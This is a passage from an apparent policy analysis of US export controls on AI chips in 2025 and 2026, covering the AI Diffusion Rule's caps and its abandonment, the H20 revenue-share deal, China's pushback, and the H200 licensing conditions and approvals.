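A company from any country outside the embargoed group could apply to become a national validated end user. It needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. Each approval came with its own allowance, which grew until 2027 and did not count towards the national cap.

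| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with government assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 269,900 |
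| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

By 2027 one validated company could have had more than six times the standard cap for a whole country. BIS set the company allowances to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It kept the national cap low partly to push large buyers into the validation programme, where it could impose conditions on them.

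An applicant had to have no ties to military or intelligence bodies in the embargoed countries, and to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. It had to account for its chips twice a year, disclose its customers, and explain how it could verify that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The rule also prohibited windows in the core server areas. It was less clear about whether a national authorisation required an arrangement between the two governments. One passage made this a condition, while another said only that the United States might seek assurances first.

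Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single authorisation let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, within these limits:

- No more than 25% of its total computing power could be outside the trusted group.
- No more than 7% could be in any single country outside that group.
- A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

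A US cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with at most 70,000 of them in India. Those 70,000 would have exceeded India's national cap, and several US companies could have done the same. The rule favoured American cloud companies over local ones in much of the world, provided the American companies also expanded in the United States.

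### The control on model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run the model without repeating the training, and can more easily remove its safeguards. The rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Licence applications for exports to companies from outside the trusted group faced a presumption of denial.

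The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less capable than the best published one. The capability threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and that controlling weaker closed models would achieve nothing because foreign developers already offered similar ones.

The rule also covered some foreign-made models, because BIS treated the chips used to train a model as the plant that produced it. The rule therefore partly restricted the rental of computing power. If a US cloud company trained a model above the threshold for a Chinese customer, handing over the weights could be an unlicensed export, and the cloud company risked liability for helping. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* describes the result as an effective restriction on renting chips to Chinese developers.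 This restriction did not cover smaller training runs, and the rule placed no new restrictions on using a finished model over the internet.

### What an Indian developer could have bought

Under the small-order exemption, an AI developer headquartered in Bengaluru could have bought 1,699 H100s a year for its own use in India without a licence, or 5,097 over the three years. By a rough calculation, 1,699 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 4.7 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so BIS had good reason to think the exemption posed little risk of enabling frontier training.

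A supplier selling 10,000 chips to India in a single order would have needed a licence, which would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four. The sale would have used a fifth of India's allowance through 2027. A cluster built with the whole allowance could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about 59 days, but it would have left nothing for other licensed buyers in India.

An Indian developer that wanted 100,000 chips would have had to become a national validated end user. It could have reached that number by the end of 2025 if BIS had approved it in time. Without special permission, it could not have used the chips to train a model covered by 4E091 outside the trusted group, but it could have served models to its customers, trained smaller ones, and fine-tuned a frontier model using up to a quarter of the original training operations.

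It could also have rented chips in India from a US cloud company with universal status, but the same prohibition barred that company from renting chips for frontier training to a customer from outside the trusted group. A developer in Poland or Brazil would have had the same options and numbers. The change was especially awkward for a Polish company, because a data centre operator across the border in Germany had to promise not to rent it chips for frontier training.

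### The reasoning behind the rule

One argument for the rule was that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could leave most of the chip trade alone if it controlled the largest purchases, since leading developers were planning clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. BIS argued that advanced models stored abroad could be stolen or diverted even in an allied country, so frontier training should stay in places with low risk or under strict security. Spreading the technology in stages would also give the government time to study each generation of models before it became widely available.

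They also had a commercial aim. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says that the rule was meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay in the lead, and it tried to balance that need against this aim by setting limits on universal validated end users. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes Raimondo as saying that the rule would keep the most advanced AI technology away from foreign adversaries.

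### The objections

Oracle objected before BIS had published the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, wrote that it would shrink the world market for US chip firms by 80% and hand that market to China. The figure is hard to believe, because the rule set no cap for the United States, the largest market, or for 18 other rich economies. The worry about Chinese competition was more reasonable for the long run than for 2025. In June 2025 Jeffery Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Even ignoring the chips' lower speed, that total would fill only about four countries' caps under the rule.

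Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule misguided and said it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. He overstated the effect on gaming hardware, because BIS had extended an existing licence exception for chips not meant for data centres to every country outside the embargoed group. His broader complaint, that officials would be deciding how American companies sold their main product around the world, was accurate. BIS expected the rule to generate only about 800 additional submissions, which is low for a worldwide requirement, even with the exemptions.

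Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule divided the EU's single market by letting only ten of the 27 member states buy chips freely. Polish ministers protested that their country was a close ally and a member of NATO. BIS could reply that Poland might obtain a higher cap through government assurances and that Polish companies could seek validation. However, it gave only general criteria for the trusted group and did not explain why Poland, Portugal or Israel failed them. If BIS was concerned about chips being diverted, a Polish data centre was an unlikely place for that to happen.

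The new administration made similar arguments. In statements quoted by Jenner & Block, Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes the decision to drop the rule as unsurprising. Companies had been given four months to prepare and comment before they had to comply, but this delay also let the new administration abandon the rule before any of the caps had an effect. As a result, nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced diversion or driven buyers to Huawei.

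### What replaced it in May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that Kessler had told officials not to enforce the rule. He called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the administration would share American AI with trusted countries, a policy it later pursued through bilateral deals. BIS promised to repeal the rule formally and write a replacement. In the meantime, it issued three guidance documents.

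One guidance document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS presumed that companies had designed or made them with US technology and without the necessary licences, and US rules prohibit dealing in goods exported or produced in violation of the controls. The first press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US law. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS published an updated release on May 16. The new wording referred only to alerting industry to the risks.

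The second was a policy statement on training AI models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it treated supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers as a red flag. The supplier had to investigate whether the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List. This restriction was much weaker than the one it replaced, since a supplier that investigated and found only commercial uses could go ahead.

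BIS also advised exporters on how to detect diversion. According to the National Law Review, the May guidance drew their attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 6,000 or 7,000 H100s.

Exporters still needed licences for China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, as Mondaq points out. But the January rule had rewritten the paragraphs containing these requirements. For the most powerful chips, it replaced the list of countries and the headquarters test with a single worldwide requirement, while keeping the older wording for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. Someone who read the regulations literally and ignored the worldwide requirement could conclude that an exporter needed a licence to send a Chinese company's subsidiary in Brazil a weaker chip but not an H100.

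BIS did not rule out this reading in writing until May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### A rule that stayed on the books

An agency normally repeals a regulation by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS had issued only a press release, so the text of the EAR did not change, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes. A company that shipped 10,000 H100s to Poland without a licence in July 2025 would technically have broken the law, relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule.

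*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent the White House a rule listed as repealing parts of the framework on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it in March. In late August, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still contained the conditions for validated end users.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned whether a press release could suspend a regulation. In November 2025 she asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress overturn them.

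According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action that Congress could review, because Commerce had not begun the formal steps and the old rule remained in the regulations. But it found that the order not to enforce the old rule was itself a rule, which BIS had never submitted to Congress. The office cannot make an agency comply, and BIS left the caps unenforced until it repealed them in November 2026. By then the business of renting chips to Chinese companies had grown.

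## The H20: restricted, then licensed for a share of revenue, 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, its main AI product in China, to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. About five weeks later, the administration announced that it would not enforce the worldwide rule. By August it was granting licences for the H20, and officials expected 15% of the revenue in return.

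### The April letters

The government used "is informed" letters, as it had for the A100 and H100 in 2022. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its link to other chips), or a combination of the two. The requirement applied to sales to China, the other arms-embargoed countries, and companies headquartered in any of them.

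The 2023 thresholds did not cover either measure. It is unclear whether "combination" in the new requirement meant the sum of the two speeds, which is 4.9 terabytes per second for the H20. Because BIS did not publish the letters, a rival designing a chip for China would have had to ask the agency what the requirement covered.

Officials told Nvidia that they wanted to address the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 supercomputer rule could already require a licence in such cases, but only if the supplier knew where its chips were going. About 4,500 H20s are enough to meet that rule's definition of a supercomputer, since each chip performs 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and the threshold is 200 quadrillion. After the letter, every sale needed a licence, whatever Nvidia knew about the buyer's plans. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought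 Chinese developers had probably broken the supercomputer rule already. One of its examples, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, was the machine on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model.

The restriction contradicted press reports from earlier that week. According to Data Center Dynamics, these had claimed that the administration would not restrict the H20, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On April 14 officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, and the company informed investors the next day.

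Nvidia forecast charges of up to about $5.5 billion for expected losses on chips it had already made and components it had promised to buy. The forecast did not include missed sales. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the final charge was $4.5 billion, less than forecast because it had reused some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter.

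The same requirement applied to AMD's MI308. AMD forecast charges of up to about $800 million (AMD, 2025) and confirmed a charge of about that size in August (AMD, 2025). The charge turned what would have been an operating profit for the quarter into an operating loss of $134 million.

### The reversal in July

Huang lobbied against the restriction for months and met Trump in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia announced late on July 14 that the government had assured it licences would be granted, and that Huang repeated the news on CGTN, a Chinese state television network. AMD received a similar assurance for the MI308. The licence requirement remained in place, as ABS News Service's *Nvidia Says U.S. Has Lifted Restrictions on A.I. Chip Sales to China* (2025) pointed out, so Nvidia still had to apply for each customer.

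Huang's case for the sales was largely about software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a system called CUDA, and moving a large project to another manufacturer's chips takes a lot of work. Huang wanted the world to build AI on an "American tech stack", and compared this to the dominance of the dollar. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was more concerned about Huawei, which he argued would have the entire Chinese market to itself if Nvidia left and could spend the profits on better chips. Both men thought a weaker American chip could keep Chinese developers dependent on the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

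This argument depends on whether each H20 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the total. BIS estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to meet Chinese demand. Huawei could sell nearly all of those even if Chinese customers could also buy the H20, so the H20 would mostly have added to China's computing power that year. The argument is more convincing over a longer period, since a customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia. It also assumes that the Chinese government will tolerate the dependence.

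The administration had another reason to reverse itself. In April, during the dispute over tariffs, China had restricted exports of rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Lutnick said in July that the H20 decision was part of the agreement on magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths, but he later called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in the talks in Geneva and London. These statements do not prove that officials restricted the H20 in April as a bargaining tactic, but they make the security explanation harder to accept, because obtaining magnets does not reduce the risk that H20s will be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

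John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on July 18 to object. Ten days later, a group of 20 security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked Lutnick to restore the restriction. They denied that the H20 was outdated and stressed how well it runs trained models. They were right that it does some of this work well, such as answering one user at a time.

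### Fifteen percent of revenue

Huang met Trump again in early August. Trump said that he asked for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China and that Huang persuaded him to accept 15%. AMD agreed to the same share for the MI308. McKay estimated in *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* that the proceeds would exceed $1 billion a quarter if sales returned to their earlier level. That is plausible, since 15% of the $8 billion that Nvidia had expected to lose in one quarter is $1.2 billion.

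Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) describes disbelief among security, economics and legal experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the deal as a reversal of Trump's earlier position on national security. BIS is supposed to judge whether an export is dangerous, and a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military. Trump answered that the H20 was "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025). If so, the April restriction had been unnecessary, and it is unclear what the companies were paying for. Taking a share of every approved sale also gives the government a financial reason to approve more of them. Bessent nevertheless presented the arrangement as a model for other firms that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China (Fortune, 2025).

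The government never published the terms. Tom's Hardware reported that, days after confirming the deal, the White House was still working out how it would operate and whether it was legal. BIS issued licences for some Chinese customers in August, but Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) describes the 15% revenue share only as an "expectation" that officials had expressed. Nvidia warned its shareholders that a request for such a payment could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. By November officials were talking about 15% "or more", and there was still no regulation.

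### Was it legal?

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." This binds Congress as well as the president, so a new law could not have authorised an export tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied the ban to a charge of 0.125% on the value of cargo leaving American ports, which Congress had approved as a "user fee" for maintaining harbours. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* recounts that the Court found the charge was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much a ship uses the harbour.

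A share of chip revenue has the same defect. It rises with the value of the sale, although BIS does not do a hundred times more work on an order a hundred times larger. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was clearly not a user fee, contrasting it with a docking fee at a government port, which pays for a service. The Tax Policy Center also considered the arrangement an export tax in effect, and suggested that neither side called it one partly because such a tax appeared to be unconstitutional.

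The 15% could be defended as a regulatory fee that helps pay for oversight. The legal question would then fall under the Export Control Reform Act instead, according to AIwire (2025). But the Act bars the government from charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, a problem several former officials raised with Export Compliance Daily (2025). One of them, Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under President Biden, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. A defender could read the ban narrowly, as covering charges for handling an application but not a share of later sales. If the companies had to agree to the payment to get their licences, that reading is difficult to maintain, and calling the payments voluntary does not help much either.

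The best argument for the arrangement is that the Constitution's ban on export taxes refers to articles exported "from any State", and TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so the ban may not protect it, even though the EAR apply to it. This argument would not apply to the statutory ban on licence fees, however.

It was also unclear who could take the question to court. An opinion article in Gulf Today (2025) pointed out that Nvidia and AMD had accepted the deal and presumably would not sue, while other companies might have to wait until they could show it had harmed them. For Nvidia's more powerful H200, the administration instead used a 25% import tariff, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* analyses.

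### Beijing's response

On July 31, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the reversal, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had "back doors", hidden functions that would let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. The idea came partly from Washington, where members of Congress had proposed bills to require such features. Nvidia told investors that these bills had led the Chinese government to question the H20 publicly, which discouraged customers. It also said that its chips had no such vulnerabilities. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, but a buyer cannot easily prove that a chip has none, and the bills also gave Chinese companies a reason to worry about future American chips.

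In August, according to press reports, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and asked large internet firms why they needed it when domestic chips were available. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior officials and contributed to the campaign against the chip. China did not announce a ban, so Nvidia and its customers had no published rule to consult. Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC to add to a stock of 600,000 to 700,000, according to AIwire, but later in August it reportedly told suppliers to stop work on the chip.

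On September 15, China's antitrust regulator also issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. By Nvidia's account, the regulator reasoned that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded products that US export controls required. On that reasoning, Nvidia could avoid discriminating only by offering China its better chips, which it needed a US licence to sell there.

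The same week, the Cyberspace Administration told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Nvidia had designed the chip, a workstation product that customers could also use for AI, to stay outside the US restrictions. Several of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. The instruction was not public, and the people who described it in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) asked not to be named. Huang responded that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it there, according to *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases*.

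The order covered a different chip, so back doors in the H20 don't explain it. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown* (Gordon, 2025) points to the progress of Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, and Beijing probably wanted to secure customers for them. It may also have wanted leverage, since American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid that week. If the aim was to support domestic chipmakers, Beijing had understood Huang's argument about dependence and drawn the opposite conclusion.

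### What Nvidia sold

In late August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said during the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had not yet shipped any H20s under its new licences. She thought Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, but she left those sales out of the official forecast. H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million.

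| Nvidia's financial quarter | H20 sales | Effect on inventory costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ended April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion, before the licence requirement | $4.5 billion charge |
| Ended July 27, 2025 | None to China; about $650 million to a customer elsewhere | $180 million of the earlier charge reversed |
| Ended October 26, 2025 | About $50 million under the August licences | |
| Ended January 25, 2026 | About $10 million under the August licences | |

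*The last sales figure is the difference between two rounded totals.*

Kress said during Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in November that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", blaming geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Both probably mattered, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the sales figures. Sales under the August licences totalled about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. The single customer outside China, which needed no licence, bought more than ten times as much. At roughly $12,000 per chip, the licensed sales amounted to about 5,000 H20s, out of the 900,000 or more that Nvidia had in stock or on order. A 15% share of those sales would have been $9 million.

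AMD did better, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, so Beijing's guidance did not stop every purchase of a licensed American AI chip.

From April 2025, Nvidia needed a US licence to sell the H20 to China. It sold none there before it received licences, and very few afterwards. A licence did not guarantee sales, because Chinese customers also had to consider what their own government wanted. The same problem hindered sales of the RTX Pro 6000D, which needed no US licence. In its November forecast, Nvidia assumed no revenue from AI chip sales to Chinese data centres in the following quarter.

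## Applying for a licence to sell the H200 in China, December 2025 to November 2026

US policy changed again within weeks of that forecast, when President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It preceded Nvidia's flagship chips at the time, and American AI companies were still using it. Its TPP is almost seven times the H20's, so the administration was offering to license a much stronger chip than the one it had restricted in April.

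Trump said the sales would take place under conditions that protected national security and that President Xi Jinping had responded positively, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. Eastland and Ford write in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the decision followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and that the agreement also covered AMD's MI325X.

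Press reports gave Huawei's progress as another reason. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, disputed this in a letter to Lutnick on December 12. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he wrote that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally, through shell companies, from suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. He expected its next chip to be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories. If he was right, Huawei was a weaker competitor than the White House believed, and selling H200s to China would mostly add to the country's computing power rather than take sales from Huawei.

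The announcement did not change the regulations. Exporters could apply for licences in December, but the presumption of denial stayed in place until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new rule on January 15, 2026. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

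### The two ceilings

The January rule kept the licence requirement and changed only how BIS reviews applications. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the memory that holds the data a chip is working on, and the measure covers memory inside and outside the chip's package.

Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100. AMD lists the MI325X at 1,307.4 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so:

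TPP = 1,307.4 × 16 ≈ 20,918

The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both ceilings.

| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory speed in GB per second (must be below 6,500) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP ceiling. BIS evidently based the limit on a product already on the market, as it did in 2022, but this time it wanted to allow the product.

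The second ceiling limits memory speed, which the 2023 thresholds did not, but it is too high to affect the H200. A 70-gigabyte model can generate at most about 68 tokens a second for a single user on an H200, compared with 57 on an H20. The H200 is therefore better than the H20 at both training and running models.

Eligibility also depends on the route and the buyer's location. The Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

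### Protecting American supply

BIS applies the presumption of denial unless an applicant provides nine certifications or sets of information, or commits to filing them before export. BIS expected the new policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application, though collecting the information would surely take longer.

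In the first item, the applicant identifies the product, reports how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there, and gives the chip's TPP, memory speed and capacity, link speed and peak power consumption. If any specification has changed since launch, the applicant has to explain why.

The applicant then certifies that it will not fill a Chinese order if this would delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It also certifies that production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips of a similar or more advanced generation for American users.

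This promise is hard for Nvidia to make if it is read strictly. TSMC manufactures the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related versions of the same process, so a new batch of H200s for China could use capacity that might have gone to Blackwell chips for American customers. The promise is much safer for H200s that Nvidia already has in stock. The allowance for normal lead times is also open to interpretation, since a company with a year-long waiting list could call a year normal.

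### The 50% cap

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the applicant has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The US total covers the period from the chip's first commercial shipments in the United States to the date of the application.

Suppose a company has shipped 1,000,000 chips of one model to American customers and 300,000 to China:

Cap = 50% × 1,000,000 = 500,000

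Remaining allowance = 500,000 − 300,000 = 200,000

If American customers then buy another 100,000, the cap for later applications rises by 50,000. Chips that an American cloud company buys for a data centre in Ireland do not count, because they are not for use in the United States.

In the preamble to the rule, BIS stated the cap in numbers of chips, but the regulation uses aggregate TPP. Both measures allow the same number of chips when every chip has the same TPP. If each chip in the example has a TPP of 15,000, the American shipments have a total TPP of 15 billion and the cap is 7.5 billion, which again allows 500,000 chips.

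Because the cap is cumulative, it gives the largest allowance to chips that have already sold well in the United States, and none to a chip made only for China. For example, Nvidia could design a chip with half the processing and memory speed of a B200. Its TPP of about 18,000 and memory speed of about 4,000 gigabytes per second would be below both ceilings. But its cap would be zero until it shipped to American customers, who would have little reason to want it if they could buy a full B200. The cap therefore discourages designing chips specifically for China, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. BIS also wrote in the rule's summary that a chip had to be commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, although the regulation does not repeat that condition.

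Outsiders cannot easily check whether a firm has kept to the cap. By May 2026, BIS had approved at least 300,000 MI325Xs for China. To export them all, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 to American customers for use in the United States, but it does not publish unit sales by model.

### What the exporter must certify about the buyer

The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List, and no military user or company on that list may have remote access to the chips. The exporter must therefore separate civilian from military use customer by customer, which BIS described in 2022 as hard to do in China.

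Some of the requirements cover remote access to the chips. The exporter must obtain and submit to BIS a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, which are the checks the buyer makes on its own customers' identities. The exporter must also list anyone the buyer intends to rent the chips to who is located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Belarus. A carmaker that wants the chips for its own engineers can manage this, but Alibaba and Tencent run large cloud businesses, and a full list of customers who might use a new cluster could be very long and soon out of date.

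Buyers that rent out computing power face two further restrictions on models trained on the chips. They may not transfer the models' weights to any end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give military users or listed companies remote access, directly or indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

It is unclear how the first restriction applies to open models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. If it trained one on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would transfer them to many undisclosed users, and the restriction, read literally, would require BIS's permission. The rule has no exception for published weights, unlike the January 2025 control on model weights. The restriction on remote access is just as hard to apply to a public chatbot, whose operator may not know which of its users work for the military.

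The applicant must also describe the physical security of the buyer's site. Unlike the abandoned worldwide rule, the January rule sets no minimum standard. BIS can still refuse a licence if it finds the description inadequate.

BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considered appropriate. It can verify American shipments from company records and US customs data. But once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, compliance depends mostly on the buyer keeping its promises about renters, model weights and security. US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect the site.

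### The laboratory test

Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory picks the sample itself and confirms that the chips' TPP, memory speed, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The exporter then files the laboratory's certificate with BIS through SNAP-R.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and carry out the tests there. It cannot be controlled by a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have a financial interest in any party to the sale. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names a replacement.

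In its press release, BIS said the tests verify a chip's "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities and functions. The test would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip than it had described, which had not been the main problem in earlier years. The A800 and H20 caused disputes even though their specifications were public and below the limits.

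### Through the United States, and the 25% tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the new policy a chip bound for China has to cross the Pacific twice, because case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States and the testing laboratory has to be there. The test could easily have taken place in Taiwan. The detour makes more sense as a way to raise money, because it turns the chips into American imports, which the government can tax. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that foreign-made chips have to enter the United States, where they are subject to a 25% duty, before they can be exported under licence.

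Trump imposed the duty in a proclamation on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers a narrow range of advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X, but exempts chips for American data centres.

A tariff is easier to defend in court than the 15% share of H20 revenue, because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports but not on imports. Members of Congress nevertheless argued, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo, that taking 25% was probably illegal because the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging for licences. The administration can answer that the 25% is a customs duty paid by the importer, separate from the licence application. That answer is less convincing because BIS will review an application favourably only if the chips are shipped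 by a route on which the duty applies. The members also warned that the money would encourage the government to approve more sales than was safe, and collecting it through customs does not remove that incentive.

Accounts differ on what the 25% payment applies to. MeriTalk refers to profits, while Eastland and Ford describe a share of revenue and list it among the conditions of the January rule. That rule does not mention a payment. The 25% duty applies to the chip's value when it enters the United States. If a chip is valued at $20,000 on import and sells in China for $25,000, the duty is $5,000, or 20% of the revenue. Under customs law, the government normally refunds most of the duty on goods that are re-exported, so the arrangement can raise much money only if the government withholds that refund.

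### The licence records

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records covering December 2025 to May 11, 2026. Licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to provide them on request to the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committee, according to the Office of Rep. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used the committee's power to publish such records if it determines that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

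Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 25.5%, in 21 applications. Applications must include a purchase order, so the larger figure reflects at least conditional orders from specific customers.

The approvals went to internet companies, carmakers and others. EconoTimes gives the division between Nvidia and AMD for most of the large buyers.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total approved |
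|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | 75,000 |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video company | | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | | 43,000 |
| Li Auto | Not reported | Not reported | 8,260 |
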